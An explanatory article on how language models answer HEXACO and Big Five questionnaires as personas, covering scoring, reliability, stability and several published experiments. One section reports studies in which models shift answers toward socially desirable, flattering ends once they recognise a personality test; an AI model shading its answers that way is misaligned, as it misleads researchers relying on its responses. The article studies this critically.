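# How language models infer personality traits from persona descriptions, and whether the traits last through generated dialogue

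## Personality inventories, persona descriptions and the meanings of "stable"

A large language model is a computer program that writes by predicting what comes next, which it has learned to do from a large amount of text. A persona description is a short text about a person, often giving no more than an age, a sex, a job and some circumstances. A persona card gives the description in fields such as age, occupation, social background and current problem. Given a persona description, the model can fill in a personality questionnaire as that person and then write their side of a conversation. Many descriptions leave out personality, so what the model associates with, say, a widowed bus driver of 52 determines the questionnaire scores, which are then called inferred traits.

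Researchers have tested whether inferred traits are consistent with one another and whether they persist in generated dialogue. In a 2025 experiment on emotional support conversations, personas were more emotional and less extraverted after the dialogue than before it. Whether this shift is a failure of the simulation depends on what counts as "emotional" on the questionnaire and how stable a real person would have been in the same conversation.

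### Six dimensions, and how they differ from five

Personality psychologists place people on a few broad dimensions. They found these mostly by collecting a language's personality adjectives, having people rate themselves or their acquaintances on them, and looking for adjectives whose ratings rise and fall together. Early work in English produced the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Later studies in Dutch, French, German, Hungarian, Italian, Korean and Polish repeatedly found six dimensions (Mottola, Abbamonte and colleagues, 2023, *Construct and criterion validity of the HEXACO Medium School Inventory Extended (MSI-E)*). The psychologists Kibeom Lee and Michael Ashton named the six-dimensional model HEXACO, after the dimensions' initials, with an X for extraversion. The examples below follow Lee and Ashton's descriptions of high and low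 scorers in *The HEXACO Personality Inventory*.

| Dimension | Someone with a high score | Someone with a low score |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty-Humility | won't manipulate others for gain | flatters people to obtain favours |
| Emotionality | wants comfort when in difficulty | worries little even under stress |
| Extraversion | is confident addressing a group | feels awkward as the centre of attention |
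| Agreeableness | forgives people who did wrong | holds grudges |
| Conscientiousness | checks work for mistakes | decides on impulse |
| Openness to Experience | becomes absorbed in art or nature | has little time for radical ideas |

HEXACO's Extraversion, Conscientiousness and Openness are close to their Big Five namesakes, while Honesty-Humility has no real counterpart there. Mottola and colleagues describe the other two traits, Agreeableness and Emotionality, as rotated versions of Big Five dimensions. HEXACO Agreeableness includes even temper, which the Big Five places at the low end of neuroticism, and Emotionality combines the vulnerability in neuroticism with the sentimentality in Big Five agreeableness. For example, if a man shouts at other drivers but never worries, his temper raises his neuroticism score in the Big Five. In HEXACO it lowers his Agreeableness instead, and his Emotionality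 stays low.

Emotionality has four facets, or narrower traits: fear of physical danger, worry, dependence on others for comfort, and sentimental attachment. Replication Index's *The Structure of Neuroticism* (2020) defines sentimental attachment as a disposition to respond strongly to bad things that happen to other people, including fictional characters. Someone can score high on this facet and be otherwise quite untroubled. According to the SAPA Project, an online personality survey, Ashton and Lee chose the label "Emotionality" partly because it is less pejorative than "neuroticism". The two traits also differ in content, so a reader who takes "more emotional" to mean "more neurotic" will misread many results.

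Researchers have measured this overlap in people, usually with the Pearson correlation, *r*. It runs from −1, when one set of scores falls along a straight line as the other rises, through 0, when there is no linear relation, to 1, when both rise together along a straight line. Ashton and Lee (2009), in *The HEXACO–60*, found a correlation between Emotionality and neuroticism of .53 in 464 college students and .40 in 734 adults in Oregon, who had filled in the two questionnaires nine years apart. Squaring the students' correlation shows that the two scales share a little over a quarter of their variation.

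Ashton and Lee also found that neuroticism in the students correlated −.51 with HEXACO *Extraversion*, almost as strongly as with Emotionality. This is because HEXACO Extraversion includes a social self-esteem facet, so agreeing that one sometimes feels worthless, or is unpopular, lowers the score. Lee and Ashton write in their history of the inventory that this facet replaced one for expressiveness, which translators had found hard to render. In the Oregon sample, which had not answered the self-esteem statements, the correlation was only −.27, though the nine-year gap must account for some of the drop. So a persona who becomes despondent, perhaps over a problem they bring to the conversation, can lose Extraversion points without becoming any less talkative.

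### From answers to a score

The HEXACO-60 consists of sixty statements, ten for each dimension. The respondent rates each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Some statements are reverse-keyed, meaning that agreement counts against the trait. One example, for Emotionality, is "I worry a lot less than most people do." Before averaging, the scorer reverses these answers, so that 5 becomes 1, 4 becomes 2 and 3 stays 3, as *Scoring Keys for the 60-Item Version* sets out.

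Suppose a persona answers the six ordinary Emotionality statements with 4, 5, 4, 3, 4 and 4, which add up to 24, and the four reversed ones with 2, 2, 3 and 1. Flipping the reversed answers gives 4, 4, 3 and 5, which add up to 16. The score is the total, 40, divided by 10, or 4.0. Without flipping, the score would be 3.2, and a markedly emotional persona would seem only moderately emotional. In Ashton and Lee's student sample, women averaged 3.64 on this scale and men 2.93, so 4.0 is high for either.

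Reversed statements also guard against respondents who agree with everything, a reasonable concern with a language model. A persona that answered 5 to all sixty statements would score 3.4 on Emotionality, where four statements are reversed, and 2.6 on Honesty-Humility, where six are. Neither score looks absurd, so the contradiction is visible only in the individual answers or in Cronbach's alpha.

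Alpha measures how far the statements in a scale agree with one another across a group of respondents. In its standardised form, with *k* statements whose average correlation with each other is *r̄*, it is

α = *k r̄* / (1 + (*k* − 1) *r̄*).

Ashton and Lee found an average correlation of .27 among the ten Emotionality statements in their student sample. The formula then gives 2.7 / 3.43, or about .79, and they report .78. Internal consistency for their six scales ranged from .73 to .80 across the two samples. The full 200-statement inventory reaches .87 to .91 because its scales are longer, although its statements correlate slightly less with one another on average.

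These figures provide a human baseline, which a simulation can exceed. Real people who dread storms don't always cry at partings. If a group of personas had an alpha of .95 on ten such varied statements, the model would probably have settled on one overall idea of each persona ("she is the emotional type") and based every answer on it.

### How a model answers as somebody else

*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) describes one careful way of giving a questionnaire to a model. Each prompt began with an instruction to respond in a way that matched a description, followed by the description, a single statement such as "I value cooperation over competition", and a rating scale. One description mentions mushroom ravioli, a father the speaker has never met, a mother who works at a bank and a job in an animal shelter. Nothing in it concerns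 cooperation, so the model has to infer an answer.

The researchers compared the probabilities that the model assigned to each option on the scale as a continuation of the prompt, and took the most probable one as its answer, rather than asking the model to write an answer out. They also presented each statement separately, so that no answer could depend on another statement. Pasting in the whole questionnaire and letting the model write sixty numbers is much simpler, but the model then produces later answers with the earlier ones in its context, and some of the consistency may come from matching them.

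Serapio-García and colleagues used fifty short descriptions and many variations in wording to obtain 1,250 sets of responses from each of 18 models in the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT families. The scores were more reliable, and related more sensibly to other measures, in larger models and in models with extra training to follow instructions. All of these models are now old, but the researchers' warning is still relevant. A model may give reliably agreeable answers to a questionnaire without behaving agreeably in other tasks.

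That is why researchers also use observer ratings. A self-report score comes from the answers a model gives as the persona, while an observer rating comes from a separate reader, human or model, who scores the persona from its writing. When the subjects are people, both methods can use nearly the same questionnaire. For example, Mottola and colleagues gave parents the inventory their children had filled in, reworded in the third person.

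People's ratings of their own personality agree only moderately with ratings by people who know them. In Ashton and Lee's study, 462 students were also rated by a close acquaintance, whom they had typically known for three years. The correlations between self-report and observer rating ran from .47 for Conscientiousness to .62 for Emotionality. A reader with one transcript has far less information than such an acquaintance, so almost perfect agreement between the reader's ratings and a persona's self-report would suggest that the persona had been announcing its traits. When the same model plays the persona and then rates it, agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two people, because the self-report and the rating rest on the same associations between words and traits.

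### Traits, states and a bad afternoon

A trait is a pattern of thinking, feeling and behaving that holds across time and situations. A state has the same content but lasts for a shorter period. For example, a person can be talkative at lunch and withdrawn by four o'clock. The length of that period is a matter of convention. *Character strength traits, states, and emotional well‐being* lists earlier research in which a state covered anything from the current moment to the past week.

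Whole trait theory, developed by the psychologists Fleeson and Jayawickreme, defines a trait as a distribution of states. A person's extraversion is the whole spread of their more and less extraverted moments, with an average and a width, and a questionnaire answer roughly reports the average. *The Dirichlet Dual Response Model* points out that two people can therefore choose the same answer while behaving quite differently. Someone who is at 3 all week and someone who swings between 1 and 5 can both answer 3.

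Ordinary people's Big Five states vary widely from moment to moment. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* (Bauditz, Gander and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier estimates that differences between people account for only 18 to 33 per cent of the variation in these states. The remaining two thirds to four fifths is variation within the same person. Extraversion varies most and agreeableness comparatively little.

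Comparisons between a questionnaire and a transcript need to account for the subject of the conversation. One HEXACO-60 statement concerns feeling cheerful "on most days", but a conversation about a redundancy or a bereavement shows the persona on an unusually bad day. An observer who reads it will probably see less cheer and more need for comfort than the questionnaire recorded. A person would show the same gap, so the gap alone doesn't prove that the model has stopped portraying the character consistently. Conversations on different subjects would be better evidence. If the persona were just as subdued when planning a holiday, the upsetting subject would no longer explain much of the gap.

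### Four things that "stable" can mean

In the simplest sense, "stable" means that a persona gets the same score when someone runs the questionnaire again. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so two runs can differ even with identical prompts. Serapio-García and colleagues remove that randomness by taking the most probable option, which stays the same if the prompt does. Their procedure therefore ensures near-perfect repeatability, so rewording the prompt is a more informative test.

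Agreement between two questionnaires is a harder standard. Serapio-García and colleagues gave their models a 300-statement Big Five inventory and a 44-statement one, and checked whether scores for the same trait correlated across the two. They also required that correlation to exceed the correlations with other traits by at least .40 on average, because otherwise a model that rated every pleasant persona high on everything would pass. When one questionnaire is HEXACO and the other Big Five, the correlations found in humans are a sensible target. Among Ashton and Lee's students, the three closely matching dimensions correlated between .74 and .80. Emotionality and neuroticism correlated at only .53, so a simulation in which they correlated at .95 would have lost the distinction between them.

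A researcher can also do a round trip by scoring a persona, having the model write something as that persona, scoring the text and comparing the two results. "Stable" then means that the trait carries over into the text. The comparison depends on the persona's answers, the model's writing, the situation in the text and the habits of whoever reads it, so a low correlation alone isn't enough to tell which of them was responsible.

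In the last sense, a persona is stable if the model expresses its traits about as strongly at turn forty of a conversation as it did at turn two. A gradual departure from those traits is called persona drift.

A persona can pass one of these tests and fail another. A model might return identical questionnaire scores on every run but write dialogue in the same warm, articulate voice for every persona. A character might also be consistently subdued throughout the dialogue after a questionnaire scored it as highly extraverted. When a paper reports "stable personality", it helps to check first which two scores the researchers compared.

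### Averages can hold still while people move

Scoring each member of a group twice allows two further comparisons. A mean-level shift is a change in the group's average. Rank-order stability is how well the members keep their places relative to one another, and researchers usually report it as the correlation between the first and second scores. For example, three personas might score 2, 3 and 4 on Emotionality before a conversation. If they score 3, 4 and 5 afterwards, the average has risen by one point, but the differences between them are unchanged, so the correlation is 1. If they score 4, 3 and 2, the average is the same, but their order has reversed, so the correlation is −1.

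*Do students’ personality traits change during medical training?* reports both measures for 244 students between their first and sixth years. Average agreeableness rose by 0.72 standard deviations (the standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely scores spread), which is a large change, while average extraversion rose by only 0.04. The correlations between first-year and sixth-year scores were similar, at .50 for agreeableness and .55 for extraversion, so the students had changed places to about the same degree on both traits. The averages alone would have made extraversion look stable and agreeableness unstable.

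For simulated people, the distinction affects how much a shift in scores matters. If every persona becomes half a point more emotional in conversation, a researcher can still compare anxious characters with calm ones, and could even subtract the half point. If the personas change rank, the original scores no longer show which characters are more anxious, and correcting the average won't fix that. A correlation can also be low when no persona's score has changed much, because if a model gives all its personas nearly the same score, small random differences can change their order.

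Human personality traits change more than people expect. In *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026) asked 887 Americans how much different things change over a lifetime, and the respondents ranked the Big Five below nearly everything else on the list. The researchers then analysed eight long-running surveys with 166,971 participants. Average change in the Big Five was comparable to change in life satisfaction, health, income and similar measures, and often greater. Those changes took years, so they don't justify an apparent change in a persona's underlying character within ten messages. The fluctuation of human states is a much better comparison for that.

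### No true score to find

A psychologist can check a real person's score against what friends say about them and how they behave. No such evidence exists for an invented bus driver. If one model gives him an Emotionality score of 2.6 and another gives him 3.4, no fact about him makes either score wrong.

Researchers can still test such a persona, or better a few hundred of them, for coherence, meaning whether the scores fit together as human scores do. Ashton and Lee's samples suggest that statements about worry and about needing comfort should go together, though loosely, and that the six dimensions should be largely independent, since no two of the scales correlated as highly as .30. If honest personas are also organised, forgiving and curious nearly every time, the model has in effect divided the personas into good characters and bad ones.

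Accuracy is a separate question that requires comparison with real people, which can be done for groups. In Ashton and Lee's data, women averaged 1.23 standard deviations above men on Emotionality among the students, and 0.96 among the Oregon adults. A model whose female personas scored about one standard deviation above its male personas would match the population on that point. If they scored three above, the model would be exaggerating a real difference into a stereotype, even if its questionnaire answers were perfectly coherent. For a single persona, accuracy makes sense only if the description comes from an actual person who has answered the same sixty statements. Even then, a short description may not contain enough information, because two bus drivers of the same age and circumstances can have quite different personalities.

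## One thousand template personas answer a HEXACO questionnaire

Ji, Tang and Kejriwal (2024), in *Is persona enough for personality?*, stated some traits in a thousand persona descriptions and checked whether the model's questionnaire answers reflected them. They left one trait out of every description to see how the model would fill the gap, and included details such as income and marital status to see whether these affected the scores. They used GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo, which OpenAI released in 2023 and has since replaced several times.

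### Eleven sentences per persona

Each description had one demographic sentence, which a program filled in at random with an age from 18 to 80, a gender, a marital status, a number of children and a household income between $26,500 and $223,000. The researchers excluded a few combinations, such as single people with children and divorced people under 30.

The other ten sentences described personality. GPT-3.5-Turbo had used Lee and Ashton's official descriptions to write two sentences for the high end of each HEXACO dimension and two for the low end. For each persona, the researchers picked five of the six dimensions at random, set each one to high or low, and added the matching sentences. One persona was a single 22-year-old woman with an income of $67,000. She was high in Honesty-Humility and Emotionality and low in Extraversion, Agreeableness and Conscientiousness, and her description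 left out Openness.

The model then rated the sixty statements of the HEXACO-60 as that person, one statement per prompt. Ji and colleagues flipped the ratings for reverse-worded statements, averaged the ten ratings for each dimension, and labeled the average "high" if it was above 2.5 and "low" otherwise. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered for all 1,000 personas and GPT-4-Turbo for 100 of them.

### Low traits came back high

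GPT-3.5-Turbo returned the assigned level for 3,594 of the 5,000 traits, or 71.88 per cent. A model that rated every trait high would have scored 49 per cent, because that share of the traits was assigned high. In 99.07 per cent of its 1,406 errors, GPT-3.5-Turbo rated a low trait high. It correctly returned almost all of the high traits but fewer than half of the low ones.

| Dimension | GPT-3.5-Turbo: low traits recovered | GPT-3.5-Turbo: high traits recovered | GPT-4-Turbo: low traits recovered | GPT-4-Turbo: high traits recovered |
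|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty-Humility | 239 of 421 | 426 of 426 | 33 of 39 | 43 of 43 |
| Emotionality | 395 of 413 | 410 of 410 | 50 of 50 | 34 of 34 |
| Extraversion | 3 of 436 | 396 of 396 | 25 of 41 | 36 of 36 |
| Agreeableness | 379 of 408 | 399 of 412 | 30 of 30 | 19 of 51 |
| Conscientiousness | 95 of 426 | 420 of 420 | 3 of 43 | 46 of 46 |
| Openness to Experience | 39 of 439 | 393 of 393 | 21 of 46 | 41 of 41 |

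Agreement varied hugely between dimensions. GPT-3.5-Turbo recovered 96 per cent of the unemotional personas and fewer than 1 per cent of the introverted ones. GPT-4-Turbo did much better with introverts, and its overall agreement was a little higher, at 76 per cent. Nearly all its careless personas still scored as conscientious, and 32 of its 51 agreeable personas scored as disagreeable, an error GPT-3.5-Turbo rarely made.

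Both models also tended to give a high score to whichever dimension the description left out. Ji and colleagues interpret this as a default to positive traits. That may be partly right, but their scoring would have produced much the same pattern without such a default.

### A cut-off that is hard to miss

The midpoint of the 1-to-5 scale is 3, so a persona that answered "neutral" to all sixty statements would count as high on all six dimensions. A persona that gave any other single answer to every statement, even "strongly disagree", would too, because the reversed statements keep such scores between 2.6 and 3.4.

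Most real people would also pass. The students in Ashton and Lee's sample averaged about 3.5 on Extraversion, with a standard deviation of about 0.6, so a score of 2.5 is about 1.6 standard deviations below average. If the scores follow a bell curve, only about 6 per cent of students score 2.5 or lower.

This weakens the finding about omitted dimensions. When a description doesn't mention a trait, 3 is a sensible answer to most of the statements about it, and the paper's rule labels a row of 3s "high". The paper reports counts of high and low labels but not average scores, so readers can't tell how many personas were neutral.

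### How an introvert becomes an extravert

The cut-off applied to every dimension, so it can't alone explain why Extraversion did so much worse than Emotionality. The questionnaire's content probably explains much of the rest. Only five of the ten Extraversion statements are about speaking up, making friends or working with others. Three are about self-esteem, such as feeling satisfied with oneself, and two are about cheerfulness and energy.

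A man who likes his own company and is content with his life might score 2 on each of the five social statements, after reversal, and 4 on each of the five about self-esteem and cheerfulness. His average would be (10 + 20) / 10 = 3.0. That is about three-quarters of a standard deviation below the mean for Ashton and Lee's students, which fits a fairly introverted person, but Ji and colleagues' rule labels him high in extraversion. If his self-esteem and cheerfulness scores stayed the same, the rule would label him low only if he scored 1 on all five social statements.

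The persona descriptions made this result likely. According to Lee and Ashton, people with very low Extraversion also consider themselves unpopular and feel less lively and optimistic than others. The two sentences for introverts mention only a preference for quiet activities alone and discomfort at large gatherings, so the model had to guess at half of the statements. By contrast, the sentences for low Emotionality cover all four facets of that dimension by mentioning physical danger, worry, keeping one's concerns to oneself and emotional detachment. Longer biographies, like those in *Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations* (2025), may leave fewer gaps.

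Gaps in the text could also explain some of the errors on Openness, since the low description doesn't mention art or curiosity about the world, but they don't explain the errors on Conscientiousness. The sentences for low Conscientiousness describe someone who avoids challenging tasks, accepts mistakes and decides on impulse, which is relevant to eight of the ten statements. If such a persona scored 2 on those eight and 4 on the two about being organised, the average would be 2.4, which is low even by this rule. GPT-3.5-Turbo still scored 331 of 426 such personas high.

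### "High" descriptions with low sentences in them

Three of the six high-trait descriptions contradict themselves. The high-Emotionality persona seeks support under stress but doesn't fear physical harm and prefers emotional detachment. The high-Extraversion persona enjoys social gatherings but may feel awkward at the centre of attention and prefer to be reserved. The high-Agreeableness persona often forgives others but also tends to hold grudges.

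The likely cause is the prompt. Lee and Ashton's official text for each dimension describes high scorers and then, after the word "Conversely", low scorers. If GPT-3.5-Turbo received the whole passage with an instruction to write two sentences, it would naturally write one about high scorers and one about low scorers. Nobody seems to have corrected the sentences before they went into the personas.

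The contradictions had little visible effect on GPT-3.5-Turbo's results, because a contradictory description tends to produce a score near 3, which is above the cut-off of 2.5. They probably explain GPT-4-Turbo's odd result on Agreeableness. A persona that both forgives people and gets angry easily has no correct level of Agreeableness, so rating 32 of these personas low isn't clearly a mistake. GPT-4-Turbo, the more capable model, may have been marked wrong because it gave more weight to a sentence that shouldn't have been in the description.

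However, the contradictions can't explain the most common error, because they appear only in the high descriptions and nearly all of the model's errors were on low ones.

### Do models give flattering answers?

A common explanation for the high scores is social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good. People show this bias on questionnaires, and there is good evidence that language models do too.

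In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave models a 100-statement Big Five questionnaire without any persona and varied how many statements each prompt contained. As the number increased from one to twenty, GPT-4's average conscientiousness rose from 3.25 to 4.20 and its neuroticism fell from 2.87 to 2.02. Across the five traits, scores moved towards the desirable end by an average of 1.20 human standard deviations. Given only five statements, GPT-4 could tell that they came from a personality survey more than 90 per cent of the time, which suggests that the shift depends on recognising the test. Telling the model that it was taking a Big Five survey shifted its scores similarly, even when the prompt contained a single statement.

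A tendency to agree with everything could produce a similar shift, so the researchers reworded the questionnaire to make agreement always count against the trait. GPT-4's shift fell by about half. When prompts contained ten statements instead of one, all eight models shifted in the desirable direction, by between 0.18 standard deviations (Llama 2) and 1.06 (GPT-4). GPT-3.5 shifted by 0.48.

This evidence does not apply fully to Ji and colleagues' experiment, which used one statement per prompt, the condition in which Salecha and colleagues found the least bias. However, Ji and colleagues' instructions referred to a "personality description", which may have been a hint. In Salecha and colleagues' one-statement condition, GPT-4's averages on the five traits ranged from 2.87 to 3.64. A cut-off of 2.5 would label this nearly neutral respondent high on all five traits, including neuroticism, where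 a high score is unflattering.

The results across dimensions partly support this explanation. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 182 of the 421 personas described as manipulative rule-breakers high in Honesty-Humility, even though the description covers every facet of that dimension. The results for careless personas also fit. But it scored 379 of the 408 grudge-holding, stubborn personas low in Agreeableness, which a general bias toward nice personas would not produce. It also scored none of the 410 high-Emotionality personas low, although worry and fear are unflattering traits.

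Averages from another experiment show a positive slant that doesn't depend on a cut-off. In *The use of ChatGPT for personality research*, de Winter, Driessen and Dodou (2024) had GPT-4 invent 2,000 people, each with an age, a gender, an occupation and three short descriptive phrases. GPT-4-Turbo then completed a ten-statement Big Five questionnaire ten times for each person. The average rating was 4.89 out of 5 for "does a thorough job" and 1.17 for "tends to be lazy". The researchers suggest that this may be because OpenAI used human feedback to make the model a pleasant assistant, or because the model learned from text in which people try to make a good impression. Another, simpler contributor is that GPT-4 had invented admirable people, such as a software engineer who is always eager to learn and a yoga instructor dedicated to other people's health.

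*The Personality Trap* (2026), which studies the reverse inference, from traits to demographics, reviews this research and concludes that questionnaires given to models may partly measure a tendency to give socially desirable answers instead of stable traits. If so, part of a persona's score would come from the model itself and would appear whichever persona it played.

### Income, gender and age

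Ji and colleagues also used one-way analysis of variance to test whether each demographic detail affected each trait in GPT-3.5-Turbo's results. This test compares the differences between groups' averages with the spread inside the groups. It produces a *p*-value, the probability of seeing differences at least this large if the detail had no effect.

Emotionality varied with income (*p* about 0.00000000001), gender (0.00008) and age (0.03). Honesty-Humility varied with the number of children. Agreeableness did too, though less clearly, and it also varied with marital status. The researchers write that demographics had no significant influence on Conscientiousness, but their results show a *p*-value of 0.0008 for gender. With thirty such tests, one or two should fall below 0.05 by chance, so the results for age are weak. The personas with children were also never single, which makes the effects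 of children and marital status hard to separate.

No demographic detail had a significant effect on Extraversion, but neither did the description's own statement that the persona was introverted or extraverted (*p* = 0.07). An explicit preference for being alone surely lowered some answers, so the tests probably used the high and low labels rather than the answers themselves. Those labels barely varied, since 829 of the 832 personas with an assigned level of Extraversion were labelled high. The result therefore can't show that the model ignores age or income when it judges how outgoing someone is.

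A *p*-value doesn't give the direction or size of an effect. With a thousand personas, even a small difference can produce a tiny one. The size can be worked out roughly, though. For two groups and *n* personas, the share of variation that the grouping accounts for is

η² = *F* / (*F* + *n* − 2),

where *F* is the statistic behind the *p*-value. For gender and Emotionality, *F* must have been about 15.6, so η² is 15.6 / 1,013.6, or about 1.5 per cent. The same reasoning gives income about 5 per cent.

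García, Aluja and colleagues (2021) measured such shares in *Exploring the stability of HEXACO-60 structure and the association of gender, age*, using answers to the same sixty statements from 10,298 people in 18 countries. Gender accounted for about 15 per cent of the variation in Emotionality, averaged across countries, and age for no more than about 1 per cent. The researchers didn't record income, but they combined occupation and education into an index of social position. This index accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation in Emotionality, with people in higher positions less emotional. It accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation in Openness, a trait on which income made no detectable difference to GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers. The clearest age trend in the earlier research they review is a rise in Honesty-Humility, which had a correlation of .25 with age in one meta-analysis.

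So GPT-3.5-Turbo seems to have given gender too little weight and income perhaps too much. The comparison isn't quite fair, because 823 of the 1,000 descriptions stated how emotional the persona was, and the label matched the description for 805 of them. Demographics could therefore change the label mainly among the other 177 personas. Analyzing those separately would have been a much better test of what the model infers from demographics alone.

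de Winter and colleagues' personas had no assigned trait levels, and their demographic patterns were only partly human. Older personas were more conscientious, with a correlation of .27 against .24 in people. They were also less extraverted, at −.28, although extraversion hardly changes with age in the human study they cite. Women and men were almost equally neurotic, with a correlation of −.04 where research on people gives −.40. Here too the model had more than demographics to go on, since it also knew each person's job and hobbies.

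### Sex as the only clue

In *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines*, Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) told six models that they were hiring managers who had just hired "Candidate A", and gave them only the candidate's sex. The models then rated the candidate on the 100-statement HEXACO inventory, using a six-point scale with no neutral option. The researchers ran each combination of model, language and sex 400 times in January 2026.

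The table gives the gap in Emotionality between female and male candidates as Cohen's *d*, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the typical standard deviation within a group. The human figures come from Lee and Ashton's survey of 48 countries, with Hong Kong used in place of mainland China.

| | English | Korean | Japanese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (US, Korea, Japan, Hong Kong) | 0.98 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
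| GPT-5.2 | 1.76 | 0.93 | 1.47 | 1.35 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.49 | 2.04 | 1.72 | 1.52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| Syn-Pro | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| HyperCLOVA X | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.18 |

Given no other information, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 exaggerated the human difference in every language, while the three models built mainly for East Asian users mostly showed little difference. Claude's gap was largest in Korean, where the human gap is smallest. The same candidate could therefore have quite a different personality depending on the researcher's choice of model and prompt language.

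The exact effect sizes call for some caution. Among people, the standard deviation in Cohen's *d* reflects how much individuals differ, but in this experiment it reflects how much a model's answers varied when it rated the same unspecified candidate repeatedly. If a model's answers varied little, a modest difference in points would produce a large *d*. The human figures are also self-reports, while the models rated somebody else, and Choi and colleagues present the comparison as one of magnitude only. These limitations don't affect the direction of Claude's result in Korean, where all sixteen Emotionality statements leaned towards the female candidate.

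Syn-Pro, a model built for the Japanese market, came close to the human gap between the sexes in Japanese, at 0.54 against 0.47, but the individual facets matched less well. Its gap in sentimentality was 0.63, compared with 0.39 among Japanese people, while its gap in fearfulness was too small. In anxiety, where Japanese women score slightly above men, Syn-Pro rated the two sexes almost the same. The overall gap is close to the human one because the exaggerated and understated facets largely cancel out.

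## The trait structure found in 310 model-written biographies

The HEXACO questionnaire gives every persona six scores because Lee and Ashton sorted its statements into six groups in advance, so it can't show whether a language model would group traits that way without the questionnaire. In *Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations* (August 2025), Sarah Mercer, Daniel Martin and Phil Swatton of the Alan Turing Institute started from single adjectives instead. They repeated a 2004 study in which Ashton, Lee and Lewis Goldberg found the six dimensions in how 310 people in the United States and Australia rated themselves on 1,710 adjectives. They replaced the people with 310 personas, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4.

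### Biographies matched to the census

Mercer and colleagues gave GPT-4 an occupation, and it wrote the rest of the biography: a name, an age between 16 and 60, some hobbies and three facts about personality, two positive and one negative. The researchers chose the occupations so that the broad occupational groups had roughly the same shares as in the 2021 census of England and Wales, but other characteristics didn't match. Even the retired personas were 60 or younger. About two-thirds of the personas were men, whereas about two-thirds of the participants in 2004 were women.

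One biography describes Maggie, a 34-year-old pet carer who watches birds and makes soap. She is patient and kind, but she sometimes tricks people into doing what she wants. Another describes an 18-year-old personal trainer whose only personality facts are "Motivated", "Disciplined" and "Can be overly competitive". Some traits are therefore given in the biographies, and GPT-4 had to infer the rest. For example, Maggie's biography describes her as manipulative but doesn't mention whether she is anxious or punctual.

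Each persona rated the adjectives one at a time on a nine-point scale, from "extremely inaccurate" to "extremely accurate", and gave a reason for each rating. The personas gave more than half a million ratings in total. The researchers dropped one word because a content filter blocked most of the answers. They dropped seven more, including "murderous", "sadistic" and "illiterate", because every persona gave the same answer.

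### How factor analysis finds dimensions

The ratings form a table with a row for each persona and a column for each adjective. Personas that call themselves "sly" nearly always call themselves "sneaky" too, so those two columns contain much the same information. Factor analysis looks for a small set of underlying scores, called factors, that can reproduce as much of the table as possible. Mercer and colleagues used a closely related method, principal component analysis. It first finds the score that accounts for the most variation, then the one that accounts for the most of what remains, and so on. Rotation then recombines these scores so that each corresponds to a distinct cluster of adjectives.

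A word's loading shows how strongly it goes with a factor, and a negative loading means it goes with the factor's opposite end. Researchers name each factor themselves after reading the words with the largest loadings, and they decide how many factors to keep by weighing several criteria that can disagree.

### Six factors or ten

Three factors in the six-factor solution were easy to recognise, and Mercer and colleagues named them Dishonesty ("sly", "deceptive"), Introversion ("ungregarious", "distant") and Disagreeableness ("sharp-tongued", "faultfinding"). The other three were Unconventionality, Dominance and Provincial, which ran from "folksy" and "unscholarly" to "sophisticated". Together the six accounted for 19.7 per cent of the variation in the ratings, close to the 20.2 per cent in the human study. None of them corresponded satisfactorily to Emotionality or Conscientiousness. Words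 about tidiness and care fell under Unconventionality, with "messy" and "planless" at the same end as "unconventional" and "free-living". GPT-4 apparently associates orderliness with conventionality.

A seventh factor was enough to bring out both missing dimensions. The researchers continued to twelve and preferred ten, because that solution had the highest average Cronbach's alpha, .73. The six-factor average works out at only .29. In the ten-factor solution, Emotionality split into three parts:

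- a gendered factor, with "womanly" and "feminine" at one end and "gentlemanlike" and "masculine" at the other
- a factor for sentimentality, named Unsentimentality
- a factor for anxiety, named Insensitivity, on which "fretful", "worrying" and "anxious" had negative loadings.

Sentimentality and anxiety are also separate facets of Emotionality in HEXACO, so that part of the split isn't very surprising. The gendered factor has no counterpart among the facets. Openness also split into a scholarly and an artistic part, and a new factor contrasted daring personas with sedate ones.

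The case for ten factors is weaker than it looks from the averages, because some of the low alphas look like a scoring artefact. In the six-factor solution, Introversion has an alpha of .97, and 28 of its 30 leading words point the same way. Dominance has an alpha of −.47, and its leading words include "mild" and "placid" along with their opposites "fierce" and "daring". A persona that calls itself fierce and denies being mild is consistent, but the calculation counts those answers as a contradiction unless the scorer flips one set of ratings, as with reversed statements on a questionnaire.

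Leaving the scores on one side unflipped can turn a high alpha negative. Unconventionality has 17 leading words on one side and 13 on the other. If any two of them correlate at .4 when they are on the same side and −.4 when they aren't, flipping gives an average correlation of .4 and an alpha of (30 × .4) / (1 + 29 × .4), or .95. Without flipping, the positive and negative correlations nearly cancel, so the average is about −.006 and alpha is −.24. The reported figure is −.2. This can't explain every low value, since Unconscientiousness in the ten-factor solution is about as evenly mixed and still reaches .45. But a negative alpha is poor evidence that the personas lack a dimension, and ten factors may have done better than six partly because more of them were one-sided.

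The words also clustered more tightly than they do in people. The largest loading in the six-factor solution was .91, compared with .66 in the human study. Some of that difference may come from the rotation, because the 2025 study used a method that lets factors correlate and can produce loadings above 1, as it did for "womanly" in the ten-factor solution.

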